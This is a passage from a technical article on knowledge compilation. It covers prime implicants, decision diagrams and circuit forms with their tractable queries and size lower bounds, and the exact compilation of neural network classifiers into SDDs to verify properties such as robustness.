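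The critics are right that Quine-McCluskey can be slow, even on trees that weren't built to make it slow. A tree of depth 3 tests at most seven yes/no features, few enough for the method to run quickly, and the main experiments stayed within that limit. When McTavish and colleagues repeated the missing-data experiment with trees of depth 4 and 5, the runs on COMPAS and Wine Quality had not finished after 12 hours, and they had to skip minimisation for expressions with more than eight variables. The finding that many near-optimal trees are duplicates doesn't depend on Quine-McCluskey, and the path-by-path test could confirm it for deeper trees.

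The polynomial-time tests rely on a short list of paths for each output. A neural network has no such list, and neither does a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees, so the result does not carry over to them directly.

### Computing only the prime implicants that matter

Often only some of the prime implicants matter. If the inputs are one-hot encoded, for instance, many prime implicants may describe only bit patterns that no real input has. The usual approach has been to list all the prime implicants and then discard the irrelevant ones, which fails when the full list is too long to write down.

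Liem and Dubslaff (2026), in *Implicit Computation of Filtered Prime Implicants*, never list the prime implicants one by one. They store the whole set as a decision diagram, a graph that tests variables in a fixed order and shares identical parts. Two extra bits per variable record whether the variable appears in a term and, if so, whether it is negated. An older algorithm by Coudert and Madre builds this diagram one variable at a time. For a function $f$ and a variable $x$, let $f_0$ and $f_1$ be $f$ with $x$ set to 0 and to 1, respectively.

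- The prime implicants of $f$ without $x$ are those of $f_0 \land f_1$.
- Those with $\lnot x$ are the prime implicants of $f_0$ that are not already prime implicants of $f_0 \land f_1$, with $\lnot x$ added.
- Those with $x$ come from $f_1$ in the same way.

The new part is three filters that work directly on the diagram. The first keeps the terms that cover at least one input from a chosen set, the second keeps those that cover the whole set, and the third keeps those that cover nothing outside it.

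The paper's example is an email program with optional signing and encryption. A user who encrypts must choose exactly one of three methods, Caesar, AES or RSA, which leaves eight valid configurations. Deciphering is slow with AES or RSA, and the task is to find the causes. Treating invalid configurations as "don't care" gives five prime implicants: "no email function", "Caesar without encryption", "encryption without Caesar", "AES" and "RSA". The first two cover only invalid configurations, so the filter removes them. Of the remaining three, "encryption without Caesar" covers all the slow configurations, and a further step selects it as the most general cause.

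This approach still builds a diagram of all the prime implicants before filtering them, so it works only if that diagram is small. The diagram is sometimes small even when there are a huge number of prime implicants. For majority on 21 inputs, it only needs to record how many inputs the term contains so far, so about 250 nodes can represent all 352,716 prime implicants. Liem and Dubslaff have released their software but leave timing comparisons with the older approach to future work, so it is still unknown how much the new approach extends the range of practical problems.

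## Which other forms make exhaustive checks fast, and when are they small?

A circuit that adds up the votes can compute the majority of 21 inputs with a few hundred gates, far fewer than the number of terms in the smallest DNF. But even deciding whether a circuit ever outputs 1 is NP-complete. Researchers have therefore looked for circuits that obey a few extra rules, each of which makes some question easy to answer.

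Converting a function into such a form is called knowledge compilation. The conversion can be very slow, but it only has to happen once. After that, each question takes polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the form's size. In *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, Darwiche and Marquis (2002) compared more than a dozen forms by how compact they are and by which questions and operations, such as AND and NOT, they support in polynomial time. They advise listing the questions and operations an application needs, then choosing the most compact form that supports all of them.

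### Decomposability and determinism

The forms in this section are circuits of AND and OR gates whose inputs are literals, so NOT applies only to single variables. A circuit is decomposable, or in decomposable negation normal form (DNNF), if the parts joined by each AND gate share no variables.

Decomposability makes it easy to tell whether the output is ever 1. We go through the gates from the inputs upwards and mark each one that can be 1. An OR gate can be 1 if at least one of its parts can. An AND gate can be 1 if all of its parts can, because parts that share no variables can be set independently. The AND rule can fail in an ordinary circuit. For example, both parts of $x \land \lnot x$ can be 1, but never together. Fixing some variables leaves a circuit decomposable, so the same procedure decides whether a condition P that fixes them forces the output to be 0.

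Every DNF without contradictory terms is a DNNF, and so is the circuit for the three-input neuron in the first section:

$$[\lnot C \land (A \lor B)] \lor [C \land A \land B]$$

A circuit is deterministic if no input sets two branches of the same OR gate to 1 at once. A circuit that is both decomposable and deterministic is a d-DNNF. The neuron's circuit is decomposable but not deterministic, because A and B can both be 1. Replacing $A \lor B$ with $A \lor (\lnot A \land B)$ makes the circuit deterministic without changing the function.

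Determinism makes counting easy. For each gate, we compute the share of inputs that make it 1. A literal has share 1/2. At an AND gate we multiply the shares, since the parts depend on separate variables. At an OR gate we add them, since no input makes more than one part 1. In the repaired circuit, $A \lor (\lnot A \land B)$ has share 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and combining it with $\lnot C$ at an AND gate halves this to 3/8. The other side, $C \land A \land B$, has share 1/8. The total is 1/2, so the neuron fires on 4 of its 8 inputs. The same arithmetic on the original circuit gives 5/8, which is wrong because it counts the input 110 twice.

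Counting also shows whether the output is always 1, which is true if the share of inputs with output 1 is 100%. To test whether P forces a 1, we fix the variables in P and check whether the share is now 100%.

Darwiche and Marquis knew of no polynomial-time method that decides with certainty whether two d-DNNFs compute the same function, but there is a fast randomised test. It treats AND as multiplication, OR as addition and $\lnot x$ as $1 - x$, and substitutes random numbers for the variables. Equivalent d-DNNFs always give the same result, because each function has exactly one polynomial in which no variable is squared. Different functions almost always give different results. With 1,000 variables and arithmetic modulo a 61-bit prime, the chance of missing a difference is below one in a quadrillion.

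In practice, determinism can be hard to confirm. *A canonical generalization of OBDD* (Capelli, Choi and colleagues, 2026) notes that deciding whether a given OR gate in a DNNF is deterministic is coNP-complete. A circuit wrongly labelled as a d-DNNF may give wrong counts without warning. Decision diagrams avoid this problem because their structure guarantees determinism.

### The neuron as a decision diagram

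An ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) is a decision diagram, as described in the previous section, that tests its variables in one fixed order. Each node tests one variable and has one exit for 0 and one for 1. With the order A, B, C, the neuron needs four nodes.

| Node | Variable | If 0 | If 1 | Share of inputs giving 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 (start) | A | N2 | N3 | 1/2 |
| N2 | B | output 0 | N4 | 1/4 |
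| N3 | B | N4 | output 1 | 3/4 |
| N4 | C | output 1 | output 0 | 1/2 |

Two paths lead to N4, one for A = 1 and B = 0 and the other for A = 0 and B = 1. In both cases, the answer depends only on C.

A node that tests $x$ is equivalent to the circuit $(\lnot x \land \text{left}) \lor (x \land \text{right})$. Its OR is deterministic because $x$ can't be both 0 and 1, and its ANDs are decomposable because no path tests $x$ again. Every OBDD is therefore a d-DNNF, and counting works as before. Each node's share is the average of the shares at its two exits. Starting from the bottom, N4 has 1/2, N2 has 1/4 (the average of 0 and 1/2), and N3 has 3/4 (the average of 1/2 and 1). N1 averages 1/4 and 3/4 to get 1/2, so the count is four of the eight inputs.

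Because of the fixed order, we can also combine two diagrams. Suppose we want to prove that at least one of A and B is 1 whenever the neuron fires. A violation would be an input that makes the neuron fire while A and B are both 0. To check for one, we AND the neuron's OBDD with an OBDD for $\lnot A \land \lnot B$ and see whether the result can reach output 1.

The negation needs two nodes. M1 tests A and goes to M2 if A is 0. M2 tests B and gives 1 if B is 0. All other exits give 0. We follow both diagrams together, starting from N1 and M1.

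- If A is 1, M1 gives 0, so the AND is 0.
- If A is 0, we reach N2 and M2. If B is then 0, N2 gives 0. If B is 1, M2 gives 0.

Every path ends in 0, so no input violates the property. When a property fails, the same method finds a counterexample. We can test the false claim that A is 1 whenever the neuron fires by combining the neuron's diagram with $\lnot A$. The path A = 0, B = 1, C = 0 goes through N2 and N4 to output 1, so the input 010 refutes the claim.

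Each node of the combined diagram corresponds to a pair of nodes, one from each original, so its size is at most the product of their sizes. We can negate an OBDD by swapping its two outputs, so to check that P forces a 1, we can combine P with the negated function. We can check monotonicity similarly. In the diagram, the neuron is increasing in A because N2 gives 1 only if B is 1, and then N3 also gives 1.

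For a given variable order, each function has exactly one smallest OBDD, so we can easily check whether two OBDDs are equivalent by reducing both to their smallest form and comparing them node by node. Combining many diagrams in a row can still produce a very large one, since the sizes may multiply each time. If a property has many separate requirements, it is usually safer to check them one by one.

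### Branching on several variables at once

A sentential decision diagram, or SDD, can branch on a group of variables at once. Exactly one branch condition must hold for each setting of the group. For the neuron, we can branch on A and B together.

| Condition on A and B | Output |
|---|---|
| Both are 1 | 1 |
| Exactly one is 1 | ¬C |
| Neither is 1 | 0 |

Each condition and each output is itself an SDD on fewer variables. A binary tree called the "vtree", with the variables at its leaves, determines how the variables divide into groups. An OBDD is the special case in which every division separates one variable from the rest.

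According to *Proof Systems Based on Structured Circuits* (Berkholz and Micun, 2026), SDDs with the same vtree support AND, OR, NOT and equivalence tests in polynomial time. A less restricted form, the structured d-DNNF, only requires each AND gate to divide the variables as the vtree does. OR and NOT are no longer fast, but AND still is for two circuits with the same vtree. That is enough to test whether $f$ implies $g$, which holds exactly when $f \land g$ is 1 on as many inputs as $f$.

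The table shows which questions and operations take polynomial time. "Implication" means checking whether one function in the form implies another, and "AND" means combining two functions. For the last three rows, both functions must use the same vtree or variable order.

| Form | Ever 1? | Always 1? | Implication | Equivalence | Counting | NOT | AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNF | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
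| DNF | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Blake form | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| DNNF | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| d-DNNF | Yes | Yes | No | Open | Yes | Open | No |
| Structured d-DNNF | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| SDD | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OBDD | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most of the entries come from Darwiche and Marquis, whose map predates SDDs. "Open" means that they did not settle the question. "No" means that a polynomial-time method would imply P = NP or, for NOT in some rows, that the result can be too long to write down. Even for OBDDs, implication and AND are no longer fast when the variable orders differ.

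From DNNF down to OBDD, each row is a special case of the one above it. Each extra rule makes more operations easy but makes the representations of some functions much longer. An SDD can be exponentially smaller than any OBDD for the same function. A DNF can be much shorter than any equivalent d-DNNF, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

### How the variable order affects the size

Fixing the values of the earlier variables in an OBDD's order leaves a function of the remaining ones. The smallest OBDD for that order has one node testing the next variable for each different function that can arise this way and depends on that variable.

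For parity, we only have to track whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The first variable needs one node and each of the others needs two, so $n$ inputs need $2n - 1$ nodes. For a majority vote with $n$ odd, we have to track the numbers of votes for and against until one side reaches the winning number $m = (n+1)/2$. Before then, each count can be anything from 0 to $m - 1$, so there are $m^2$ nodes. With 1,001 inputs that is 251,001 nodes, while the smallest DNF has more than $10^{299}$ terms.

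The order makes no difference to these two functions, because they treat all inputs alike. It makes a huge difference to the formula from the previous section whose clauses use separate variables:

$$(a_1 \lor b_1) \land (a_2 \lor b_2) \land \dots \land (a_k \lor b_k)$$

If we test the variables in the order $a_1, b_1, a_2, b_2$ and so on, we finish each clause before starting the next, so two nodes per clause are enough, for a total of $2k$.

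Now suppose we test all the $a$ variables before any of the $b$ variables. If $a_i$ is 0, $b_i$ must be 1. Different settings of the $a$ variables therefore impose different requirements on the $b$ variables, so the diagram needs a separate route for each of the $2^k$ settings and has $2^{k+1} - 2$ nodes in total. For 20 clauses, this order needs 2,097,150 nodes, compared with 40 for the good order.

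Beate Bollig and Ingo Wegener proved in 1996 that finding the best variable order is NP-hard. Software therefore relies on rules of thumb and trial swaps, so a compiler may run out of memory only because it used a bad order.

### Functions with no small diagram

For most functions, no variable order makes the OBDD small. Listing each node's variable and two exits fully describes an OBDD with $s$ nodes, and takes about $\log_2 n + 2\log_2 s$ bits per node. There are $2^{2^n}$ functions of $n$ inputs, so almost all of them need descriptions of nearly $2^n$ bits. For 30 inputs, all but a tiny fraction of functions need more than 20 million nodes. The same argument applies to every form in the table and to unrestricted circuits. As with the smallest DNF, we can conclude little from it about trained classifiers.

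Single neurons are easier. After $i$ inputs, the partial sum has at most $2^i$ possible values. The other $n - i$ inputs can add at most $2^{n-i}$ different amounts, so many partial sums lead to the same answers and can share a node. Taking the smaller limit at each level gives fewer than $3 \cdot 2^{n/2}$ nodes in total when $n$ is even. A neuron with 40 inputs therefore needs at most about 3.1 million nodes, although its truth table has 1.1 trillion rows. Small whole-number weights reduce the number of nodes further, which helps when compiling networks.

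Large weights can still cause exponential growth. Kazuhisa Hosaka and colleagues proved in 1997 that some threshold functions need a number of nodes that grows at least as fast as $2^{\sqrt{n}/2}$ under every variable order. In 2020, Alexis de Colnet proved that some threshold functions have no polynomial-size DNNF either.

Even very simple formulas can be hard to compile. In *The Compilability Thresholds of 2-CNF to OBDD*, De Colnet, Laarman and Lee (2026) study random CNFs with two literals per clause and a number of clauses proportional to the number of variables, $n$. They prove that the following almost always holds once $n$ is large enough:

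| Number of clauses | Smallest OBDD |
|---|---|
| Fewer than $n/2$ | Polynomial in $n$ |
| Between $n/2$ and $n$ | Exponential in a power of $n$ |
| More than $n$ | A single output, 0 |

The reason can be seen in a graph with a point for each variable and a line between any two variables that share a clause. With fewer than $n/2$ clauses, the graph consists of separate pieces with at most one loop each, so a suitable order keeps few clauses unfinished at any time. Beyond $n/2$, a large piece with many loops appears. Every order then has a stage at which many clauses, no two of which share a variable, have one variable tested and the other untested. Each such clause roughly doubles the number of cases to distinguish, as in the bad order above. Beyond $n$ clauses, the formula is almost always contradictory, so its output is 0 for every input.

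If no clause contains a negation, contradictions are impossible and the OBDD remains exponential above $n/2$. But these are results about very large $n$. One of the bounds that de Colnet and colleagues use for formulas without negations is

$$\frac{2^{w/(8d^2)}}{n}$$

where $d$ is the largest number of other variables that share clauses with any one variable, and the "pathwidth" $w$ measures how far the graph is from a simple chain. With $d = 3$, the pathwidth has to be 7,200 before the numerator reaches $2^{100}$, so the bound says almost nothing about a formula with a few hundred variables.

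A SAT solver can find a satisfying input for any 2-CNF, or prove that none exists, in polynomial time. In the middle range, it is therefore easy to check directly whether a satisfying input exists, but infeasible to write out an OBDD first. A classifier's properties can be easy to prove even when compiling it fails.

### Limits for SDDs and DNNFs

Lower bounds on the size of richer forms often come from communication problems. Suppose Alice knows the values of the half of the variables that an OBDD tests first, and Bob knows the rest. Alice can follow the diagram as far as her values allow and tell Bob which node she has reached, and Bob can then finish the computation. If the OBDD has $s$ nodes, her message needs only about $\log_2 s$ bits. So if Bob can't compute the function with fewer than $c$ bits from Alice, the OBDD must have at least about $2^c$ nodes.

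In *New Limits for Knowledge Compilation and Applications to Exact Model Counting*, Beame and Liew (2018) extend this idea to SDDs. They prove that if a function has an SDD of size $s$, Alice and Bob can compute it by exchanging about $(\log_2 s)^2$ bits, for some nearly even division of the variables. A function that needs $c$ bits under every such division therefore has no SDD much smaller than $2^{\sqrt{c}}$. They use this bound to show that some DNFs with two literals per term require exponentially large SDDs. Some of these functions have small decision diagrams if different paths may test the variables in different orders, so the fixed vtree that makes SDDs easy to combine also makes them large here.

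DNNFs can also be very large, even though they have no fixed vtree. *Parameterized Compilation Lower Bounds for Restricted CNF-formulas* (Mengel, 2018) shows this with systems of parity equations, each of which requires an even number of 1s among some of the variables. For suitable systems of $m$ equations in at least $32m$ variables, every DNNF has size at least $2^m/4$. With 100 equations and 3,200 variables, that is $2^{98}$, about $3 \times 10^{29}$. Each equation on its own has a tiny OBDD, so the large size comes entirely from combining them.

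These bounds don't depend on P differing from NP. They also apply to the many model-counting programs whose search corresponds to a DNNF, even if the program always branches on the best variable. Yet the solutions of these systems are easy to count, because Gaussian elimination finds the number of independent equations and each of these halves the number of solutions. A form with parity equations as building blocks could represent the same functions compactly.

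Other forms besides DNNFs also lack small representations of some functions whose solutions are easy to count. *The Limits of Tractable Marginalization* (Broadrick, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) studies a broad class of arithmetic circuits that includes d-DNNFs and the other standard forms with fast counting. Circuits in this class also make it easy to count only the solutions with a given number of 1s. The paper gives a function whose solutions are easy to count after fixing any of its inputs, but hard to count by number of 1s if P differs from NP. Under that assumption, no circuit family in the class represents this function compactly.

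### Formulas that resemble trees

A formula compiles well if its variables interact in a tree-like way. Treewidth measures how close the graph that joins variables sharing a clause is to a tree. It is 1 for a tree, 2 for a single loop, and $n - 1$ if all $n$ variables are directly connected. A related measure uses a graph with a point for each variable and each clause, where each clause is joined to its variables.

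For a fixed treewidth $k$, a CNF has an OBDD of polynomial size, and *On Compiling Structured CNFs to OBDDs* (2014) shows that a compiler can find one in polynomial time. But the degree of the polynomial grows with $k$. Mengel cites an earlier result that a CNF of size $n$ has a DNNF of size $2^{O(k)} n$, where $k$ is now the treewidth of the graph that includes clauses as vertices. If we ignore constants, then for $n = 1{,}000$ and $k = 10$ the DNNF bound is about a million, while an OBDD bound of the form $n^k$ is $10^{30}$.

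*Compilation and Fast Model Counting beyond CNF* (2025) extends this kind of result to d-DNNFs for systems with constraints other than clauses. For any subset of a constraint's variables, the different ways of fixing them must leave only a limited number of different constraints. Parity meets this requirement because the remaining constraint is always "odd" or "even", but majority doesn't because the number of votes still needed can take many values.

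### Tree decision diagrams

Capelli and colleagues introduced the tree decision diagram (TDD) to combine the benefits of tree-like structure with the convenience of OBDDs. Whereas an OBDD goes through the variables in a single order, a TDD follows a vtree, handling separate blocks of variables on their own and then combining the results. For a majority vote, the nodes for a block can represent the possible numbers of 1s in it. If one block has three 1s and its neighbour has two, the corresponding pair of nodes leads to the node for five 1s in the larger block.

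The defining rule of a TDD is that each pair of nodes leads to at most one node above it. As a result, no setting of a block's variables can satisfy two of the block's nodes, so the diagram is deterministic, and a program can verify this from the structure alone. A TDD on $n$ variables with at most $k$ nodes per block has size at most $2nk^2$.

Like OBDDs, TDDs have a unique smallest form for each vtree and fast AND, NOT, counting and equivalence tests. When they represent CNFs of treewidth $k$, the power of $n$ in their size doesn't grow with $k$, which is impossible for OBDDs. A compiler only has to build a small TDD for each clause, join them with AND, and shrink the result after each step.

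An SDD has a unique standard form, but Capelli and colleagues point out that this form can be exponentially larger than the smallest SDD for the same function. Joining two SDDs in standard form can also increase the size exponentially when the result is converted to standard form.

TDDs still need a separate node for each distinct function that can remain after fixing the variables in a block. *Factor Rank* (de Colnet and Szeider, November 2026) showed how to reduce this number with linear algebra. Its example is the middle bit of the sum of two 2-bit numbers, $x_1x_2$ and $x_3x_4$, which equals $x_1 \oplus x_3 \oplus (x_2 \land x_4)$. The table has a row for each value of the first number and a column for each value of the second.

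| $x_1x_2$ | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All four rows are different, so a TDD needs four nodes for the block $x_1x_2$. But the last row equals the first minus the second plus the third. An algebraic tree decision diagram, or ATDD, stores only enough rows to produce the others by adding and subtracting multiples of them, so here it stores three.

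The saving can be exponential. The "hidden weighted bit" function counts the 1s in its input and, if there are $k$ of them, outputs the $k$-th bit. For infinitely many $n$, every vtree has a block that leaves exponentially many different functions, but $n + 2$ stored rows are always enough. ATDDs still support counting, AND, OR and NOT in polynomial time, and each function has exactly one ATDD for a given vtree.

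In 2025, Onaka, Nakamura and colleagues had already used subtraction in circuits that support the same operations as SDDs but are more succinct. De Colnet and Szeider contributed the unique form, which reduces an equivalence test to comparing two files. They verified their core results in Lean, but not the running times. However, an ATDD consists of arrays of numbers, which are harder to read as logic than a decision diagram. It is unclear how much ATDDs help with real classifiers, because only prototype compilers and a preliminary experimental study exist so far.

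### A barrier for every possible form

All of these lower bounds concern particular forms. *Knowledge compilation and theory approximation* (Selman and Kautz, 1996) shows more generally that no form is both compact and fast to query for every function, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The argument encodes every 3-SAT problem of a given size in a single function.

1. Take $n$ variables and list every possible clause with three different variables. There are $\binom{n}{3}$ ways to choose the variables and 8 ways to negate them, so 100 variables give 1,293,600 clauses.
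2. Add a new "switch" variable $s_i$ for each clause $c_i$, and replace the clause with $\lnot s_i \lor c_i$. If the switch is 1, the original clause has to hold. If the switch is 0, the new clause is true anyway and has no effect.
3. Let $F_n$ be the AND of all the new clauses. This is a CNF whose length is proportional to $n^3$.
4. Any 3-SAT problem on the $n$ variables is a selection from the list. To pose it, set the switches of its clauses to 1 and all the others to 0. The problem has no solution exactly when this condition forces $F_n$ to be 0.
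5. Now suppose that every function with a short CNF has a compiled form of polynomial size, on which we can check in polynomial time whether a condition forces a 0. Then a single compiled copy of $F_n$ lets us solve every 3-SAT problem on $n$ variables in polynomial time.

With three variables, for example, there are eight clauses and eight switches. A solution exists unless all eight switches are on. The compiled form of $F_3$ would have to give the right answer for all 256 settings of the switches.

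Step 5 sets no limit on how long the compilation takes. If a compiler produced a small result for every $n$, even with unlimited time, all of NP would be in a class called P/poly. This class contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time given a polynomially long "advice" string that depends only on the size of the input. Here the advice is the compiled form of $F_n$.

Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1980 that the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its second level. Consider a question like "For every X, is there a Y that passes a quick check?" Good advice would let a computer find such a Y whenever one exists. We could therefore ask, "Is there an advice string that leads to a valid Y for every X?" This puts the "is there" layer before the "for every" layer. Repeating the exchange reduces any larger number of layers to two.

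*Space Efficiency of Propositional Knowledge Representation Formalisms* (2011) develops this into a general theory of problems with one part that is known in advance and another that changes with each question. For the hardest problems in the theory's version of NP, preprocessing the fixed part into a polynomial-size result cannot make the remaining work polynomial unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

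Most complexity theorists doubt that the hierarchy collapses, but nobody has proved that it doesn't. Such a proof would also settle P versus NP. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Aaronson explains that this means the permanent, a polynomial resembling the determinant, has no arithmetic circuits of polynomial size. The result doesn't settle P versus NP itself. October's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't remove the barrier either, because the new 3-SAT algorithms still need more than polynomial time.

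A particular trained model may still have a small form despite the barrier. The barrier is that no form works for every function as $n$ grows, and $F_n$ is an artificial function designed to contain every 3-SAT problem of its size. A trained classifier with a fixed number of inputs is a single function, which may have a small OBDD under some order or a small d-DNNF without the usual restrictions. The barrier also concerns forms that can answer questions about every possible condition, and an engineer who needs to prove ten specific properties may be able to do so without one. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) makes a similar point about P versus NP, noting that SAT solvers could work well on the problems people care about even if P ≠ NP.

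Showing that a given model has no small form is much harder. If a compiler runs out of memory, another order, vtree or form might still succeed. Ruling them all out would require a lower bound for that specific function, so in practice people find out whether a network compiles by trying to compile it.

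## How is a trained network turned into such a form?

If a network's inputs are bits and its neurons have step activations, every neuron receives and outputs only 0s and 1s, so it computes a Boolean function of its inputs. Shi and colleagues compile such a network by first turning each neuron into a decision diagram over its own inputs. They then combine these diagrams, working from the input side to the output, into one SDD over the network's input bits.

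### Compiling one neuron exactly

The exact method for a single neuron was designed for naive Bayes classifiers, which Chan and Darwiche (2012) compile in *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (first published in 2003). These classifiers treat each feature as a separate piece of evidence. Each feature's value adds a fixed amount to a total, and the answer is yes if the total reaches a threshold. With yes/no features, this is the same kind of function as a neuron.

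The algorithm goes through the inputs in a fixed order and keeps the running sum. Two sums can share a node if both give the same answer for every setting of the remaining inputs. To recognise such cases, it stores with each node the whole range of sums for which the node is correct. Chan and Darwiche call this range the equivalence interval.

The neuron from the first section fires when $1.15A + 0.95B - 1.05C \ge 0.52$. Once A and B are fixed, only C is left, and there are three possibilities:

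- If the sum so far is below 0.52, the output is 0 whatever C is.
- If it is at least 0.52 but below 1.57, the output is ¬C.
- If it is 1.57 or more, the output is 1 whatever C is.

Setting A = 1 and B = 0 gives a sum of 1.15, while A = 0 and B = 1 gives 0.95. Both sums are in the middle range, so they lead to the same node. The algorithm explores that node only once, because when it reaches the second sum, it finds the stored range and reuses the node.

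To find a node's range, we shift the range at each of its two exits back by the amount that the exit adds to the sum, and keep the overlap. For the starting node, this gives the range from −0.43 up to, but not including, 0.42. We could add any number in this range to the neuron's sum without changing any of its eight outputs. This matches the range of thresholds that the truth table allowed in the first section. Chan and Darwiche give a medical example with three pregnancy tests, where the estimated probability of pregnancy before testing is 87%, but any value from 68.4% to just under 97% would give the same diagnoses.

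As the previous section showed, the diagram for a neuron with $n$ binary inputs needs at most $2^{n/2}$ nodes, up to a small constant factor. The running time is about $n$ times that. Chan and Darwiche found much smaller diagrams for classifiers trained on real data. Many of the features have more than two values, so 22 features can have 100 trillion combinations.

| Data | Features | Possible inputs | Upper bound on nodes | Smallest diagram found |
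|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in Congress | 16 | 65,536 | 774 | 396 |
| Heart scans | 22 | 4 million | 6,153 | 609 |
| Chess endgames | 36 | 100 billion | 917,488 | 59,905 |
| Mushrooms | 22 | 100 trillion | 100 million | 43,638 |

Classifiers with random weights were less compressible. With 30 binary inputs, their diagrams had 50,000 to 66,000 nodes on average, depending on the variable order, compared with a bound of 98,317. Chan and Darwiche attribute the difference partly to the many zeros in the probabilities learned from real data.

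### Neurons with whole-number weights

For a neuron that takes all 256 pixels of an image as input, the exact method's bound is about $2^{128}$ nodes, which is too large to be useful. Shi and colleagues therefore use a variant for neurons whose weights and threshold are whole numbers. Many input settings then give exactly the same sum, so the method needs only one node for each possible sum at each stage.

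Take a neuron with five inputs that fires when

$$2A + 2B + C + D - E \ge 3$$

The table shows the sums that can arise before each input is tested. A sum is "undecided" if the remaining inputs can still lead to either answer.

| Next input | Possible sums so far | Undecided sums |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| C | 0, 2, 4 | 2 |
| D | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3 |
| E | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3 |

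A full decision tree would have 31 nodes. Merging nodes with equal sums leaves 19, and removing those where the output is already decided leaves seven in the final diagram. For example, if the sum is 4 before C is tested, the neuron will fire whatever the remaining inputs are, because only E can lower the sum, and only by 1.

In general, if the absolute weights total $T$, the running sum can take at most $T + 1$ values, so there are at most about $nT$ nodes. Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, a tutorial on these methods, gives the running time as proportional to $nW$, where $W$ is $T$ plus the absolute value of the threshold. In the example, $n$ is 5 and $W$ is 10.

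Trained weights are rarely whole numbers, so to apply the method we multiply the weights and threshold by a power of ten and drop any remaining decimals. Each extra digit we keep makes $W$ about ten times larger. For a neuron with 256 inputs and weights of average size 0.5, the bound is about 3.3 million nodes with two digits and about 3.3 billion with five. When Shi and colleagues tested this on single neurons, the diagrams grew exponentially with the number of digits kept, and the compiler ran out of memory at five digits.

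Dropping digits can also change the function. If we drop everything after the decimal point in the three-input neuron, the rule becomes $A - C \ge 0$, which gives the wrong output for two of the eight inputs. If we keep one decimal digit, it becomes $11A + 9B - 10C \ge 5$, and all eight outputs are right. A proof about the compiled diagram applies to the network with shortened weights, so that is the network to deploy, once its accuracy has been measured again.

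### Joining the neurons

The second stage works like substitution in algebra. Take a network with two hidden neurons, meaning neurons between the inputs and the output. H fires when $A + B \ge 1$, K fires when $A + B \ge 2$, and the output neuron fires when $H - K \ge 1$. The first stage produces A ∨ B for H, A ∧ B for K, and H ∧ ¬K for the output neuron. The second stage replaces H and K with their own functions:

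$$(A \lor B) \land \lnot (A \land B)$$

This is the parity of A and B. In larger networks, the compiler rewrites each node that tests a hidden neuron H as a small circuit, as in the previous section, and replaces H with its own function. This requires only AND, OR and NOT, which are all fast for SDDs with the same vtree.

How well this works depends heavily on how the neurons are connected. A convolutional network applies the same small neuron, called a filter, at many positions in an image. Shih (2019), in the thesis *Explaining Classifiers*, describes such a network for 16-by-16-pixel images. A 3-by-3 filter produces a 7-by-7 grid of bits, a 2-by-2 filter reduces this to a 3-by-3 grid, and one output neuron reads those nine bits. No neuron has more than nine inputs, so the exact method needs at most 67 nodes per neuron, including the diagram's two outputs. The compiler needs to process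 each filter only once, because it can reuse the filter's diagram with different variables at every position.

Each of the nine bits in the final grid depends on a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, and patches that are side by side share only one row or column. This limited overlap is probably a large part of why such networks compile. The grid sizes also imply that 87 of the 256 pixels, near the edges, can't affect the answer, because the filters skip positions where they don't fit.

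In a fully connected network, every neuron takes every output of the previous layer as input, so there is no such separation. Shih found these networks harder to compile and had to shrink the images to 8 by 8 pixels.

### Zeros, ones and twos

Shi and colleagues compiled the network from the first section, which tells handwritten zeros from ones, into an SDD of 5,900 nodes. The SDD gives the network's answer for all $2^{256}$ possible images, and they used it to find the three pixels that force the answer "zero".

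The table compares the accuracy and average robustness of two networks trained to tell ones from twos. Robustness is the number of pixels that must change before the network's answer changes.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Average robustness, all possible images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Average robustness, test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |

The accuracies differ by little more than one percentage point, but changing the first network's answer takes over three times as many flips as changing the second's, averaged equally over all images.

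An image's robustness can be computed from an OBDD in a single pass that starts at the outputs. At each node, the minimum number of pixel flips needed to change the answer is either the number for the branch that matches the image's pixel or one more than the number for the other branch, whichever is smaller. Averaging robustness over the test images takes one pass per image.

For all $2^{256}$ images, we can count the images at each level of robustness instead of going through them. Let $g_0$ be the network's function, and let $g_k$ be 1 on an image if the network outputs 1 on every image within $k$ flips of it. An image has this property for $k + 1$ flips exactly when the image itself and all images one flip away have it for $k$ flips, so

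$$g_{k+1} = \bigwedge_i \left( g_k|_{x_i = 0} \land g_k|_{x_i = 1} \right)$$

where $g_k|_{x_i=0}$ means $g_k$ with pixel $i$ fixed at 0. We repeat this until no images are left, do the same for the negated function, add up all the counts and divide by the number of images. This works because an image with robustness 3, for instance, is counted exactly three times, for $k = 0$, 1 and 2.

For the three-input neuron, four inputs give a 1, and only one of them, 110, still gives a 1 whichever single bit is flipped. Four inputs give a 0, and only 001 still gives a 0 whichever single bit is flipped. These counts add up to 4 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 10, and dividing by the 8 possible inputs gives the average of 1.25 found in the first section. With 256 pixels, every round requires hundreds of AND operations, so the calculation is practical only if the intermediate diagrams stay small.

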